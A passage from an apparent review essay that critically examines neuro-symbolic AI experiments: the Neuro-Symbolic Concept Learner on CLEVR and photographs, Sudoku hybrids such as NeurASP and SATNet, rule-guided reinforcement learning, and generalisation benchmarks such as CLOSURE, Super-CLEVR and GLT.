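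Mao and colleagues blame the rivals' architectures. TbD's Relate module normally spreads attention across the image from one object to others, using filters that work on neighbouring regions. In the object version, the filters work on neighbouring places in the list of objects. The order of the list is arbitrary, so two objects can be next to each other in it but far apart in the scene. The module therefore has to learn the same relation again for many different arrangements of the list.

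MAC doesn't have this problem, because its attention mechanism ignores order, but Mao and colleagues argue that attention is unsuited to quantities. Attention takes a weighted average, and the average of three identical red cubes is the same as the average of one. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the original MAC uses the same mechanism on a grid and answers 97% of counting questions correctly. Hudson and Manning credit attention with making MAC better at counting than earlier networks.

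This experiment therefore can't show what caused the gain. Converting the rivals to use object features lowered their accuracy on the full training set so much that any benefit from the features would have been hidden. If their accuracy had held up on the full set but not improved on the small one, that would have been good evidence for the executor. The masks don't identify the cause either, because they combine all the objects into one region. A proper control needs an end-to-end network designed to work with a list of objects, and later researchers built one that uses object features very well.

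### Familiar shapes in unfamiliar colours

The first test of abstraction used CoGenT, the version of CLEVR in which cubes and cylinders swap colours between training and testing. The Concept Learner scored 98.8% with the original colours and 98.9% with the swapped ones. Mascharka and colleagues had found that TbD's accuracy on the same task fell from 98.8% to 75.4%.

But when the Concept Learner learned its visual concepts in the normal way, directly from the restricted images, it used colour to tell shapes apart and generalised poorly. Mao and colleagues don't report its score in that case. To get the 98.9%, they trained the attribute operators beforehand and froze them while the concept vectors and the parser learned from the restricted images.

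This matters because the operators largely separate shape from colour. If the shape operator places red cubes close to grey cubes, a concept vector for "cube" that fits the grey ones will also fit the red ones. Mao and colleagues don't specify which images they used to pretrain the operators. If those images included cubes and cylinders in every colour, part of the system had already seen the combinations in the test. The result shows that the system can keep shape and colour apart once it has suitable operators, but not that its structure leads it to learn those operators.

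TbD had a similar weakness. Mascharka and colleagues found that it identified 90% of shapes correctly in familiar combinations of shape and colour, but only 22% in the swapped ones. Its accuracy on colours fell only from 91% to 84%. When they asked it to find the cubes in one image, it missed a cyan cube and partly attended to a brown cylinder. Further training on a modest amount of data with the swapped colours (3,000 images and 30,000 questions) largely fixed the problem. TbD then scored 96.3% on the swapped combinations and still scored 96.9% on the original ones.

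### A new colour

Mao and colleagues also tested how quickly the system could learn an eighth colour, purple. They trained it on images without purple objects, then on 100 images that each contained at least one. It then correctly answered 93.9% of questions about other images with purple objects. TbD scored 6.1 points lower, and IEP, an earlier network that also runs programs with learned modules, scored 4.6 points lower.

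The lead is real but modest. The 93.9% is not the system's accuracy on purple, because many questions about a scene with a purple object have nothing to do with that object, and a system could answer them without having learned the new colour. Mao and colleagues don't report the scores before the additional training, so it is unclear how much the 100 images contributed.

All three systems used a parser trained on the full CLEVR dataset, including questions about purple things. This probably made little difference to the Concept Learner, whose parser treats "purple" the same way as "red". Because of this training, the experiment measures how fast the systems learn to recognise a new colour, not how they learn a new word.

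### Larger scenes and longer questions

For the last of these tests, the systems trained only on scenes with fewer than six objects and questions with short programs, such as "What's the shape of the big yellow thing?" The test then added larger scenes and longer questions. To answer one of the longer questions, about the size of a cylinder, the system had to find a big sphere, then a cyan object in front of it, and then the cylinder.

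| Test set | MAC | IEP | TbD | Concept Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small scenes, short questions | 97.3% | 96.1% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| Small scenes, all questions | not tested | 92.1% | 94.5% | 98.9% |
| All scenes, short questions | 92.9% | 91.5% | 94.3% | 98.7% |
| All scenes, all questions | not tested | 90.9% | 91.9% | 98.8% |

The Concept Learner's accuracy hardly changed, while TbD's error rate rose from 1.2% to 8.1%. Mao and colleagues had even made the test easier for the competing models by removing questions that involve counting more than six objects.

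As in the previous test, the parsers of the Concept Learner, IEP and TbD had trained on the full dataset before Mao and colleagues froze them, so the parsers had already learned to translate long questions. MAC has no separate parser to pretrain, so Mao and colleagues left it out of the tests with longer questions.

The experiment therefore tests the three program-based systems' perception and execution, but not their parsing. A longer program can't make the Concept Learner's executor fail, because it applies the same hand-written operations regardless of length. Its perception could have failed, because larger scenes are more crowded and objects hide each other more often, but the 98.7% score shows that this caused few additional errors. TbD also had a pretrained parser, so its drop must come from its learned modules, which became less reliable in larger scenes and longer chains.

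This makes the comparison with TbD useful evidence that a fixed executor working on objects helps, although it doesn't separate the benefit of the executor from that of the objects. The comparison doesn't show that the system can understand longer questions than it trained on. Testing that would require a parser trained only on short questions. Later tests found that the Concept Learner's parser often fails on unfamiliar forms of question.

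### A new task and a new world

Mao and colleagues also reused the learned concepts to match images with captions such as "There is a box right of a cylinder." The perception network needed no further training, but the researchers had to write a new DSL, and the system had to learn to translate captions into it.

The original DSL is not suitable for these captions because its Relate operation starts from a single object. If a scene contains three cylinders, "right of a cylinder" doesn't identify which one to start from. On captions without this ambiguity, Mao and colleagues could translate the task into ordinary CLEVR programs for TbD and IEP. TbD scored 97.0%, the Concept Learner 96.9% and IEP 95.5%. On the full set of captions, the Concept Learner scored 97.0% and a standard network for matching images and text scored 68.9%.

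The Concept Learner's concepts transferred well, but no better than TbD's on tasks both systems could do. Its advantage was that the designers could add a new operation and immediately use it with existing concepts.

In the Minecraft experiment, the Concept Learner scored 93.3%, compared with 87.7% for the system by Yi and colleagues, even though that system had more direct supervision from labelled objects and programs. Mao and colleagues suspect that wrong labels hurt Yi's system. Objects in Minecraft often hide each other, so the detector draws inaccurate boxes, and training may then give a box the label of the wrong object. Both systems are neuro-symbolic, so the result doesn't show whether symbols help, but it suggests that learning from answers can work better than learning from noisy labels.

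### What the execution traces reveal

The first evidence for interpretability is that the system classified object properties with about 99% accuracy. Its accuracy on spatial relations was lower, but Mao and colleagues don't give a figure. They also checked the system's parser by running its programs on the true scene descriptions, and more than 99.9% of the answers were correct.

MAC, TbD and IEP don't classify individual objects, so Mao and colleagues tested the networks' concepts indirectly, with simple questions such as "How many red objects are there?" The Concept Learner got 98.7% right, TbD 96.5%, MAC 95.9% and IEP 90.6%. The Concept Learner's biggest lead over TbD and MAC was on materials, where it scored 98.7% and they scored about 92%. The questions require counting as well as recognition, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that a network has a poor concept of red.

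A person could use the execution traces to locate an error. In one example, the question was "What is the color of the big box left of the blue metal cylinder?" The program stopped at its first operation because it found no blue metal cylinder. The cylinder's scores showed that the system had correctly classified it as small, blue and cylindrical, but had mistaken metal for rubber. Another question asked for the colour of "the big metal object" in a scene with more than one. The system reported that the question was ambiguous, whereas an ordinary network would have given an answer.

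These are selected examples. Mao and colleagues did no study with human users, so they didn't measure whether people find errors faster or predict the system's mistakes better when they can see the traces.

Like the Concept Learner, TbD has steps that people can inspect. Its modules pass each other attention masks, which can be displayed as highlighted regions of the image. Mascharka and colleagues measured how often these highlights fell on the right objects, using 1,000 new images and 10,000 questions. The first version had a recall of 0.86, meaning it highlighted 86% of the objects it should have. Its precision was only 0.41, so most of its highlights were in the wrong place, largely on the background.

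The masks helped TbD's designers improve the system. They added a penalty for unnecessary attention and switched to a finer grid after seeing that the original one blurred objects that were close together. Recall rose to 0.99, precision to 0.98, and accuracy on CLEVR from 98.7% to 99.1%. This is better evidence of practical usefulness than a few example traces, although the people who benefited were the system's own designers. The Concept Learner's traces have the advantage that every step has a readable result, whereas TbD's Query and Compare modules output long lists of numbers that can't be displayed as regions.

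### Photographs instead of rendered shapes

Mao and colleagues also trained the Concept Learner on VQS, a dataset of real photographs with questions written by people. The systems they compared trained on 63,509 images and chose each answer from 18 candidates, so random guessing would score under 6%. The Concept Learner scored 44.3% and MAC 46.2%. A much simpler network, which scores each combination of image, question and candidate answer, scored 43.9%.

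The large advantage seen on CLEVR had disappeared, but Mao and colleagues report results for only one training set size, so this was not a test of data efficiency. They also had to change the system considerably. An existing grammatical parser extracted the programs and concepts from the questions, so the system no longer learned to parse. Its concept vectors started from pretrained word vectors, and its object detector had been trained on a large collection of labelled photographs.

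The experiment doesn't show why the score was low. Recognising things in photographs is much harder than telling cubes from spheres, and this affects all three systems. The Concept Learner also lost the advantage of a DSL that matches the question generator, because people who write questions about photographs don't limit themselves to the DSL's operations. A question such as "Does this man have any pens on him?" can still become a short program, but Mao and colleagues acknowledge that general visual questions also involve events and activities, which they left for future work.

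The traces from VQS show the value of interpretability and the limits of accuracy as a measure. In one, the system misclassified a sport as frisbee. In another, it correctly answered a question about a cake, but the trace showed that it had located a dish instead, an error that could not be seen from the answer alone.

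## Sudoku and other tasks where the rules are supplied

The value of supplied rules is easier to isolate in Sudoku than in CLEVR, where the Concept Learner differs from the models it is compared with in several other ways. A Sudoku puzzle is a 9×9 grid with some digits, called givens, already in place. The solver fills in the rest so that each digit from 1 to 9 appears exactly once in every row, column and 3×3 box. Designers can supply these rules and measure how much less training data a hybrid needs, or withhold them and see whether it learns them from solved puzzles.

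### Twenty-five examples against 216,000

Kong and colleagues report that, in the first case, NeurASP, a hybrid that is given the rules, needs 25 training examples, while a recurrent relational network, which has to learn the rules, uses 216,000. Both figures appear in the original papers, but they count different things.

*NeurASP* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2020) joins a neural network to answer set programming, in which a programmer writes rules and a solver finds the assignments that obey them. The network takes a picture of a Sudoku board and gives each of the 81 cells a probability for each possible content (empty, or a digit from 1 to 9). The probability of a reading of the whole board is the product of its cells' probabilities. The solver discards readings that break a rule or leave the puzzle without a solution, then fills in the empty cells. For example, if the network gives an unclear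 digit a 0.55 probability of being a 1 and a 0.45 probability of being a 2, but the same row already has a clear 1, the digit must be a 2.

Yang and colleagues measured how many test boards the system read without a single mistake:

| Training boards | Network alone | With the row, column and box rules | Also requiring a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15% | 49% | 71% |
| 17 | 31% | 62% | 80% |
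| 19 | 72% | 90% | 95% |
| 21 | 85% | 95% | 98% |
| 23 | 93% | 99% | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

After training on 25 boards, the network alone reads every test board correctly, so there are no errors for the rules to correct. The network therefore needs 25 boards to learn to read the digits. Solving the puzzles requires no training because the solver is given the rules. Each training board has 81 labels, one per cell, for a total of 2,025 labelled cells.

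The rules help with reading, especially when the network is weak. With 15 training boards, they raise accuracy from 15% to 71%. But a board counts as wrong if even one cell is misread, so the 15% understates how well the network reads on its own. If its errors were independent, it would be reading about 97.7% of cells correctly, or making about two mistakes per board. Adding the rules reduces the data needed only slightly, from 25 boards to 23 for 100% accuracy.

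The recurrent relational network has no reading to do. Kong and colleagues write that it must learn the visual representation as well as the rules, but Palm, Paquet and Winther (2017), in *Recurrent Relational Networks*, gave it the digits directly. Each cell has a vector of numbers, and the designers link it to the 20 other cells in its row, column and box. At every step, each cell receives a message from each of its neighbours and updates its vector:

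$$m_j = \sum_{i \in N(j)} f(h_i, h_j), \qquad h_j \leftarrow g(h_j, x_j, m_j)$$

Here $h_j$ is the vector of cell $j$, $x_j$ encodes its original content, and $N(j)$ is the set of its neighbours. The functions $f$ and $g$ are small neural networks, the same for every cell and every step. Another layer turns each vector into probabilities for the nine digits, and training compares these with the solution after each of 32 steps.

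The designers supply part of the rules by specifying which cells constrain each other, and the network learns what the constraint is. It solved 94.1% of puzzles with 17 givens, the smallest number that allows a unique solution, and 96.6% when it ran for 64 steps. The links between cells are convenient but not essential, since *Matrix Shuffle-Exchange Networks for Hard 2D Tasks* (2020) reports 96.6% for a network without them on puzzles with 17 to 34 givens.

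The figure of 216,000 also needs correcting, because it includes the validation and test puzzles. The training set had 180,000 puzzles, which Palm and colleagues generated from about 38,000 distinct ones by adding digits from the solutions and relabelling the digits. They report no results for smaller training sets, so the network may need fewer than 180,000.

NeurASP uses 25 boards to learn to read Sudoku puzzles, and the rules for solving them are supplied. The relational network uses 180,000 puzzles to learn to solve them and doesn't learn to read boards. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a hybrid learns thousands of times faster, because the two systems learn different tasks.

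### The same network with and without the rules

A second experiment by Yang and colleagues is a better test of how much rules help. They trained an ordinary neural network to predict the solution from a board given as digits. After training on 63,000 puzzles in the usual way, it solved 29.1% of test boards. When they used the rules to train the same network on the same puzzles, it solved 66.5%.

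*Injecting Logical Constraints into Neural Networks via Straight-Through Estimators* (2023) reports that the second version was trained without solutions, using only the unsolved boards and the rules. The network's original designer had reached 70% with a million solved puzzles, so the rules nearly made up for a sixteenfold difference in data, although the test sets differed.

The system used the solver only in training. At test time it was an ordinary end-to-end network, so the gain came from the rules, not from a symbolic step between question and answer. The comparison with the relational network lacks a baseline of this kind. A solver would still help at test time, because the network trained with the rules fails on a third of the boards, whereas a solver with the same rules completes every board that reaches it without errors.

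Adding more rules does not always help. Yang and colleagues also trained a network to find the shortest path through a small grid with some of its connections removed. Without rules, it found the right path in 22.4% of cases. A rule that the answer must form a simple path raised this to 28.9%, and further rules about reachability and length raised it to 40.1%. Then they added a rule against using removed connections, and accuracy fell to 22.7%. The rule is correct, but Yang and colleagues think generalising was hard because the removed connections change from one example to the next. So Marra and colleagues' warning about incorrect or overly restrictive constraints also applies to some correct ones.

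Supplied rules have a clearer advantage when the task changes. To solve Sudoku-X, in which digits also can't repeat on the diagonals, Yang and colleagues added two lines to NeurASP's program and kept the trained network. For a variant with coloured boards, they had to retrain the network, but 70 boards were enough. This is abstraction in the sense of handling new tasks, although it comes from the programmer.

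### A hybrid that learns the rules

*SATNet* (2019) introduced a hybrid that starts without the rules. It is a network layer built around MAXSAT, the problem of making a set of statements true or false so that as many logical clauses as possible hold. Sudoku has 9 × 81 = 729 statements, such as "the top left cell contains a 5". One clause might require that two cells in the same row do not both contain a 5. A programmer normally writes the clauses, but SATNet learns them:

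$$\max_{v}\ \big(\text{number of clauses } j \text{ with } s_{ij} v_i = 1 \text{ for at least one } i\big)$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if statement $i$ is true and −1 if it is false. The number $s_{ij}$ is 1 if clause $j$ contains statement $i$, −1 if it contains the statement's negation, and 0 if it contains neither. A clause is satisfied when at least one of its parts is true. SATNet solves an approximate version with continuous values, so training can adjust the clauses in small steps, like the weights of a network.

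SATNet trained on 9,000 puzzles with the boards given as digits and solved 98.3% of new ones. The puzzles were fairly easy, with an average of 36 digits already filled in. A more ambitious test, visual Sudoku, replaced each digit with a picture of a handwritten one. An image network classified the pictures and passed its results to SATNet, and the two trained together. The system solved 63.2% of test boards, compared with an estimated ceiling of 74.8%, which is the chance that an image network with 99.2% accuracy classifies about 36 digits without a mistake. The hybrid seemed to have learned both the digits and the rules from pictures of puzzles and their solutions.

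SATNet had in fact learned the digits from labels. Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, found that the training objective compared all 81 cells of the output with the solution, including the givens. Because SATNet passes the givens through unchanged, the objective compared the image network's reading of those cells with the correct digits, which is ordinary training in digit recognition.

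When Chang and colleagues removed the givens from the comparison, accuracy on visual Sudoku was 0%, and the image network read digits no better than chance. The original result was unreliable even with the leak. Eight of ten runs with different random starting weights failed completely, which brought average accuracy down to 11.9%. When the boards were given as digits, SATNet scored 97.6% with or without the correction, so it did learn from symbols.

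Grounding is difficult here because the image network and the clauses depend on each other to learn. Until the clauses are roughly right, they provide no useful signal about which of the network's readings are wrong, and they can't become right while those readings are random. The Concept Learner's curriculum eased a similar problem by starting with simple questions, but visual Sudoku has no comparable starting point.

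Chang and colleagues also tried a much easier task, in which the system only had to read one digit and match it to the right output. Some versions of SATNet still did no better than chance. Careful tuning raised accuracy to 99%, partly by making the image network learn more slowly than the SATNet layer. In 2021, Sever Topan, David Rolnick and Xujie Si restored high accuracy on visual Sudoku without the leak. They first grouped the digit images by appearance, without labels, and then let SATNet learn which digit each group stood for. This avoided the circular problem instead of solving it, because the system learned to tell the digit images apart before it learned to reason.

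Kong and colleagues cite a later test that also casts doubt on how well SATNet learned the rules. When SATNet was trained on puzzles with 31 to 42 givens and tested on puzzles with 17 to 34, its accuracy fell from 98.3% to 3.2%. The rules are the same for both sets, so either the learned clauses were only good enough for easy puzzles, or the approximate solver couldn't apply them over longer chains of deduction. Representing rules symbolically therefore doesn't guarantee that a system will generalise when it has to learn those rules.

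### Small networks and 1,000 puzzles

Networks without a symbolic part now need far fewer puzzles than they once did. In 2025, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model by Guan Wang and colleagues and the Tiny Recursive Model by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau were each trained on only 1,000 very hard Sudokus. The first has 27 million weights and solved 55% of new puzzles of the same kind. The second, which has 5 million weights in its best version for Sudoku, solved 87.4%. Like the relational network, both apply the same weights many times to improve a draft answer, but their designers did not specify which cells constrain each other.

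Like NeurASP's 25, the figure of 1,000 puzzles needs qualifying, because training used about 1,000 shuffled variants of each puzzle, or about a million boards in total. Exchanging all the 3s and 7s, for example, turns one valid Sudoku into another, and so does swapping two rows that pass through the same boxes. A designer has to know which changes preserve the rules to generate these variants, so the networks received some prior knowledge of Sudoku through the data. They still had to learn the rules, and they did so from far fewer distinct puzzles than the 38,000 used to create the relational network's training set.

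These results weaken the argument that learning from few puzzles requires a symbolic component. There is still a case for using a solver, since 87.4% is well short of what a conventional program achieves with no training. Kong and colleagues argue mainly from reliability, and would consider their position refuted if a purely neural system with no checker and no constraints built into its architecture broke the rules in fewer than 1% of puzzles drawn from a different distribution than its training set.

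The best neural result they cite is from AKOrN, a network whose units behave like coupled oscillators. It solved 89.5% of puzzles in the test where SATNet, a hybrid that had to learn its clauses, fell to 3.2%, but only by making 4,096 attempts at each puzzle and choosing among them. That is still far from their 1% threshold. In Sudoku, robustness comes from having correct rules and an exact solver, and SATNet had neither.

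### Rules as advice for learning by trial and error

In many tasks the known rules are incomplete, so a solver can't complete the task from the rules alone. Reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries out actions and learns from rewards, is one way to test whether such partial rules still reduce the data needed. The agent can need millions of steps when rewards are rare. In DoorKey, a standard test, it has to find the key that matches a door, open the door and reach a goal square, and it gets no reward until it reaches that square.

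Veronese, Farinelli and Meli (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, guided an agent on larger grids with rules, such as "pick up a key if it matches the door", that an earlier system had learned on a 5×5 grid with one key. When the agent explored, each action the rules recommended was four times as likely as each action they didn't. The rules also raised the estimated value of the recommended actions, and the rules' influence declined during training. On 8×8 grids with two or four keys, the agent earned more than twice as much reward as the same learning algorithm without rules, and training took only about 5% longer.

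The gain had limits. Every method did badly on a 16×16 grid with four keys. Performance also fell when Veronese and colleagues set the level of trust in the rules close to its maximum, because the rules came from a simpler version of the task. The plain agent started from scratch, so a network first trained on the small grid would have been a fairer comparison.

In *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization*, Murari, Veronese and Meli (2026) tested a different learning algorithm. They used the rules to bias one agent's choice of actions, and gave a baseline agent the same rules as extra rewards for following them. On DoorKey with four keys, the baseline never earned any reward for completing the task, while the first agent came close to the best possible result, even on the 16×16 grid. How a system receives its rules can therefore matter as much as whether it has them.

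A second version by Murari and colleagues put the rules into the training objective. It earned the most reward on the harder tasks in a simulated office, but did worse than the plain agent on a task of touching moving balls in the right order.

These agents had ready-made symbols for things like keys and doors. In *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Dastani and Wang (2026) had their agent learn the symbols too, and tested it on tasks including a small visual Sudoku. The agent received the rules and placed one digit at a time. It wasn't told what the images meant, only whether a move had led to a violation. From this it learned to read the board well enough to block forbidden moves. On 5×5 boards, it broke a rule in 2.5% of its training episodes, compared with 100% for a standard agent.

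This partly addresses SATNet's failure. Grounding is easier to learn when the rules are fixed and feedback comes after every move, though these boards are much smaller than a real Sudoku and have no boxes. Han and colleagues also showed how the rules reduce the data an agent needs. After they trained their agent on a single forbidden move, it became less likely to make four related moves. For a rival agent that treated the violation as a penalty, only the trained move became less likely. But the rules must already be correct and complete enough to determine which moves are forbidden, and Han and colleagues leave unknown or incorrect rules to future work.

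### Where the rules add little

An ordinary network can match a hybrid when data is plentiful. *Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies* (Thoma, Vassiliades and Michael, 2026) describes a hybrid that learns its own readable rules by a process modelled on evolution. It repeatedly adds random rules, trains a network with each new set, and keeps a promising candidate. Each input was a row of eight handwritten digits, each a 1 or a 2, representing eight true or false facts. A hidden set of rules determined the correct answer. Across 150 datasets, the hybrid reached a median accuracy of about 99%.

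An end-to-end network trained on the same datasets had a median above 98% and needed much less computation than the hybrid. It occasionally failed to learn, but the hybrid also got stuck in some runs, when its network read every digit as the same one and a faulty rule still produced a fairly good score. Thoma and colleagues describe the extra computation as a tradeoff for interpretability. The hybrid produces a set of rules that a person can inspect and edit.

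The experiment can't show an advantage in data efficiency or abstraction, because the task is too small. Eight true-or-false facts have only 256 combinations, and each training set had 20,000 examples. A network could see every combination dozens of times, so it didn't need to learn the rule behind them.

*Knowledge-injection for small-cohort medical image learning* (Mertens, Pfister and Höhme, 2026) tested several ways of using clinical knowledge to detect cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver, from the MRI scans of just 19 patients. Using that knowledge to choose which image features to give the network improved results consistently, and any ordinary network could use the same method. Adding clinical rules to the training objective as logical formulas brought only small gains, which varied greatly depending on which patients were in the test group. With 19 patients, a single changed diagnosis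 shifts overall accuracy by about five percentage points, so such gains are hard to tell from chance.

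## New combinations of familiar words

The Concept Learner's own tests did not show whether its parser could handle unfamiliar kinds of question. *CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) tested this in similar systems, using questions that combine familiar phrases in unfamiliar ways. On average, a hybrid with a hand-written executor did barely better than an end-to-end network.

### Seven new families of questions

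A CLEVR question can describe an object by its position, as in "the cube left of the sphere", or by a property it shares with another object, as in "the cube that is the same size as the sphere". Shared-property descriptions occur in only some kinds of question. For example, they never occur in questions that compare two objects or in questions that join two descriptions with "and" or "or".

Bahdanau and colleagues filled these gaps with seven new families of questions. The vocabulary, the images and the underlying operations are the same as in CLEVR. One CLOSURE question, slightly reworded here, combines parts of two CLEVR questions:

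| Source | Description of the object | What the question asks |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | Another cube that is the same size as the brown cube | What colour is it? |
| CLEVR | A thing in front of the yellow thing | Does it have the same colour as the cylinder? |
| CLOSURE | Another rubber object that is the same size as the grey cylinder | Does it have the same colour as the small metal block? |

### A fixed executor with a learned parser

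NS-VQA, the system by Yi and colleagues that preceded the Concept Learner, also has a hand-written executor. Its parser is a recurrent network, and in the CLOSURE experiments this was the only part that learned, so every wrong answer came from a wrong program. The parser trained on the correct programs for all 700,000 CLEVR training questions, whereas MAC, the end-to-end network, learned from answers alone.

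On ordinary CLEVR questions, NS-VQA scored 100% and MAC 98.5%. The table shows their scores on CLOSURE before and after further training on 36 examples from each family.

| New combination | NS-VQA | MAC | NS-VQA, 36 examples | MAC, 36 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same property as an object described by position | 98.3% | 99.0% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Position relative to an object described by a shared property | 97.3% | 76.8% | 99.9% | 95.6% |
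| Comparison with a shared-property description | 96.1% | 65.3% | 100% | 80.7% |
| The same, with a description by position added | 95.4% | 66.2% | 99.8% | 83.3% |
| "Or" with a shared-property description | 69.5% | 75.2% | 99.8% | 91.3% |
| The same, with a description by position added | 50.4% | 70.4% | 99.5% | 88.4% |
| "And" joining a position and a shared property | 33.3% | 63.7% | 51.2% | 93.0% |
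| Mean | 77.2% | 73.8% | 92.9% | 90.2% |

We can conclude little from NS-VQA's small lead in the mean, because its results varied greatly between training runs. On the simpler "or" questions, the standard deviation across runs was 28 points. The results by question family are more informative. NS-VQA handled four families almost perfectly and did worse than MAC on the three with "and" or "or".

This is probably because the parser learned patterns in the CLEVR questions that are not rules of English. In all 700,000 training examples, "and" and "or" joined only descriptions that used position or simple properties, so the parser was never trained on a shared-property description that followed either word. Even a perfect executor can't correct the error, because it runs whatever program the parser produces. Bahdanau and colleagues did not test the Concept Learner, but its parser also consists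 mainly of recurrent networks.

### Correct programs, wrong answers

TbD and IEP, two of the Concept Learner's competitors, are neural module networks, which run their programs with learned modules. For example, one module might find brown things, and another might find things to the left of a given object. The design is attractive because trained modules should work in any arrangement.

Bahdanau and colleagues tested this by giving module networks the correct programs, so the parser could not cause errors. With modules like those of IEP, accuracy averaged 73.8% on CLOSURE and fell to 44.8% on the simpler "or" questions. On the most similar CLEVR questions, the same modules scored 93% to 99%.

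Bahdanau and colleagues suspected the format of the modules' outputs. Each module outputs a large grid of numbers, which can hold much more than the result of one step. A module can therefore come to depend on details in its usual neighbours' outputs that may be missing from a different neighbour's output. They designed new modules that compress their output into a single vector, and average accuracy with correct programs rose to 94.4%. In further tests, they kept the grid and either gave every module direct access to the image or made the modules share weights. Neither change was enough, which supports their explanation.

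This result also matters for interpretability. A module labelled "find the things of the same size" may do that only when combined with certain other modules, so the label alone doesn't reliably describe what the module computes.

The new modules still needed a parser, and with a learned one they scored 32.5% on the "and" questions.

### What 36 examples can repair

The program-based systems recovered quickly. Bahdanau and colleagues added 36 examples from each family to the training data, 252 in all, and repeated each 300 times so that the CLEVR questions would not drown them out. NS-VQA received only the answers to these questions and had to find the programs itself. It reached at least 99.5% accuracy on six of the seven families. MAC improved too, but on six families it remained 3 to 19 points below its accuracy on comparable CLEVR questions.

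The "and" family was the exception for NS-VQA, which scored only 51.2% on it. The parser assigned the correct programs such low probabilities that REINFORCE, which learns from sampled programs, never sampled one. When Bahdanau and colleagues supplied the programs for the 252 examples, NS-VQA scored 100% on every family.

This is good evidence for data efficiency, although the parser had already trained on 700,000 labelled programs. Once the system finds the right program for a new kind of question, the executor applies it correctly to every scene. If the search fails, more examples of the same kind may not help. MAC, by contrast, gained 29 points on the "and" questions without any search.

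### Changing the images as well

CLOSURE leaves the images unchanged, whereas *Super-CLEVR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) varies both images and questions, one aspect at a time. It replaces CLEVR's simple shapes with 21 models of cars, buses, motorbikes, bicycles and aeroplanes. It compares three hybrids with end-to-end networks, including mDETR, a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) pretrained on 1.3 million image-text pairs.

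One of the hybrids was a probabilistic version of NS-VQA. The original keeps only the most likely label for each object before running the program. The new version keeps the perception network's confidence in each label and multiplies the confidences over all the steps, much as the Concept Learner uses probabilities instead of definite sets.

In the table, the number before each arrow is accuracy under the training conditions, and the number after it is accuracy under the changed conditions.

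| Training → test | mDETR | Concept Learner | NS-VQA | Probabilistic NS-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vehicles → vehicles with textures and odd-coloured parts | 93.4% → 79.7% | 95.1% → 76.9% | 95.2% → 73.1% | 96.8% → 79.8% |
| Questions with redundant details → questions without them | 90.4% → 66.3% | 91.2% → 90.3% | 92.8% → 92.7% | 95.7% → 95.4% |
| Some concepts common, others rare → the reverse | 90.7% → 57.0% | 91.1% → 55.1% | 92.5% → 71.3% | 95.3% → 79.7% |
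| Similar vehicles in different typical colours → random colours | 82.5% → 77.0% | 87.2% → 82.5% | 90.0% → 90.1% | 94.5% → 94.0% |

The hybrids' advantage was clearest when redundant details were removed, such as "large" and "behind the cyan car" in a description of the only bus in a scene. mDETR lost 24 points, while the hybrids lost less than one. A program that runs step by step gives the same result with or without a redundant filter. On real photographs, removing redundant details lowered mDETR's score by 14.6 points and the Concept Learner's by 2.6.

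When the objects became harder to recognise, the performance of all three hybrids fell more than mDETR's. When rare concepts became common, the Concept Learner did slightly worse than mDETR, so a symbolic executor does not make a system robust to learning concepts from unbalanced data. NS-VQA held up better, which Li and colleagues attribute to training its perception and reasoning separately, so that biases in the questions and answers don't affect how it classifies objects.

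NS-VQA lost no accuracy on new combinations of shape and colour. *Super-CLEVR* nevertheless gives it a worse summary score than mDETR for this kind of robustness. Nearly all of NS-VQA's loss in that score comes from the opposite experiment, in which it was trained on vehicles with random colours and tested on vehicles with typical colours. Unfamiliar combinations cannot have caused that loss, because random colouring produces every combination.

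These are weak tests of parsing because the hybrids trained on correct programs and the questions came from familiar templates. Even a simple parser translated these questions with over 99% accuracy.

### Trees instead of programs

Designers can also build in compositional structure without writing a set of operations for every kind of reasoning. *Latent Compositional Representations Improve Systematic Generalization in Grounded Question Answering* (Bogin, Subramanian and colleagues, 2020) presents GLT, a model based on the principle that the meaning of a phrase should depend only on the words inside it. A phrase that GLT has learned in one kind of question, such as "the same size as the brown cube", should therefore mean the same in any other.

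GLT starts with single words and works up to the whole question. For every phrase, it computes a vector that represents the meaning and a list of probabilities that the phrase refers to each object in the image. Most phrases can split in more than one way. "Red metal cube", for example, could be "red" plus "metal cube" or "red metal" plus "cube". The training data does not mark the right split, so GLT computes them all and takes a weighted average:

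$$h_{ij} = \sum_{k} \alpha_{ij}^{k}\, f(h_{ik}, h_{kj})$$

Here $h_{ij}$ is the vector for the phrase that starts at word $i$ and ends just before word $j$, and $k$ is the point where the phrase splits into two shorter ones. The learned function $f$ combines their vectors. The weights $\alpha_{ij}^{k}$ add up to 1 and indicate how plausible each split is.

GLT works out which objects a phrase refers to by mixing four operations. It can keep the objects of one of the two shorter phrases within it, take the objects they have in common, combine the objects of both, or make a learned visual comparison, as "left of" requires. It finds the objects in common by taking the minimum of two probabilities, like the Concept Learner's Filter. Because every step is soft, the whole model can learn from answers alone, without the search for programs at which NS-VQA failed.

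GLT scored 96.1% on CLOSURE, 19 points above NS-VQA and slightly above the improved module network with correct programs. Bogin and colleagues adjusted the scoring of one family of questions because they are ambiguous. In "a thing behind the cube that is the same colour as the ball", the words "that is the same colour as the ball" could describe either the thing or the cube. They accepted either reading if a model was consistent. MAC's mean score under this rule was 72.4%.

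Their further experiments support the principle. Accuracy on CLOSURE fell to 87.5% when they let each word's vector depend on the rest of the question, and to 83.5% when a recurrent network computed the phrase vectors instead. Accuracy on ordinary CLEVR questions stayed above 97% in both cases, so the standard test would not have revealed the difference.

GLT also uses a good deal of prior knowledge. Its object detector was trained on 5,000 annotated CLEVR images, and Bogin and colleagues added operations for combining sets specifically for CLEVR and wrote a rule for pronouns such as "it". The principle itself is limited because some questions, such as "What is the most common shape?", require grouping and counting objects, but no phrase in the question describes those steps. On questions that people wrote about CLEVR images, GLT scored 76.2% after further training, compared with 67.0% for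 NS-VQA and 81.5% for MAC.

### The meaning of "jump twice"

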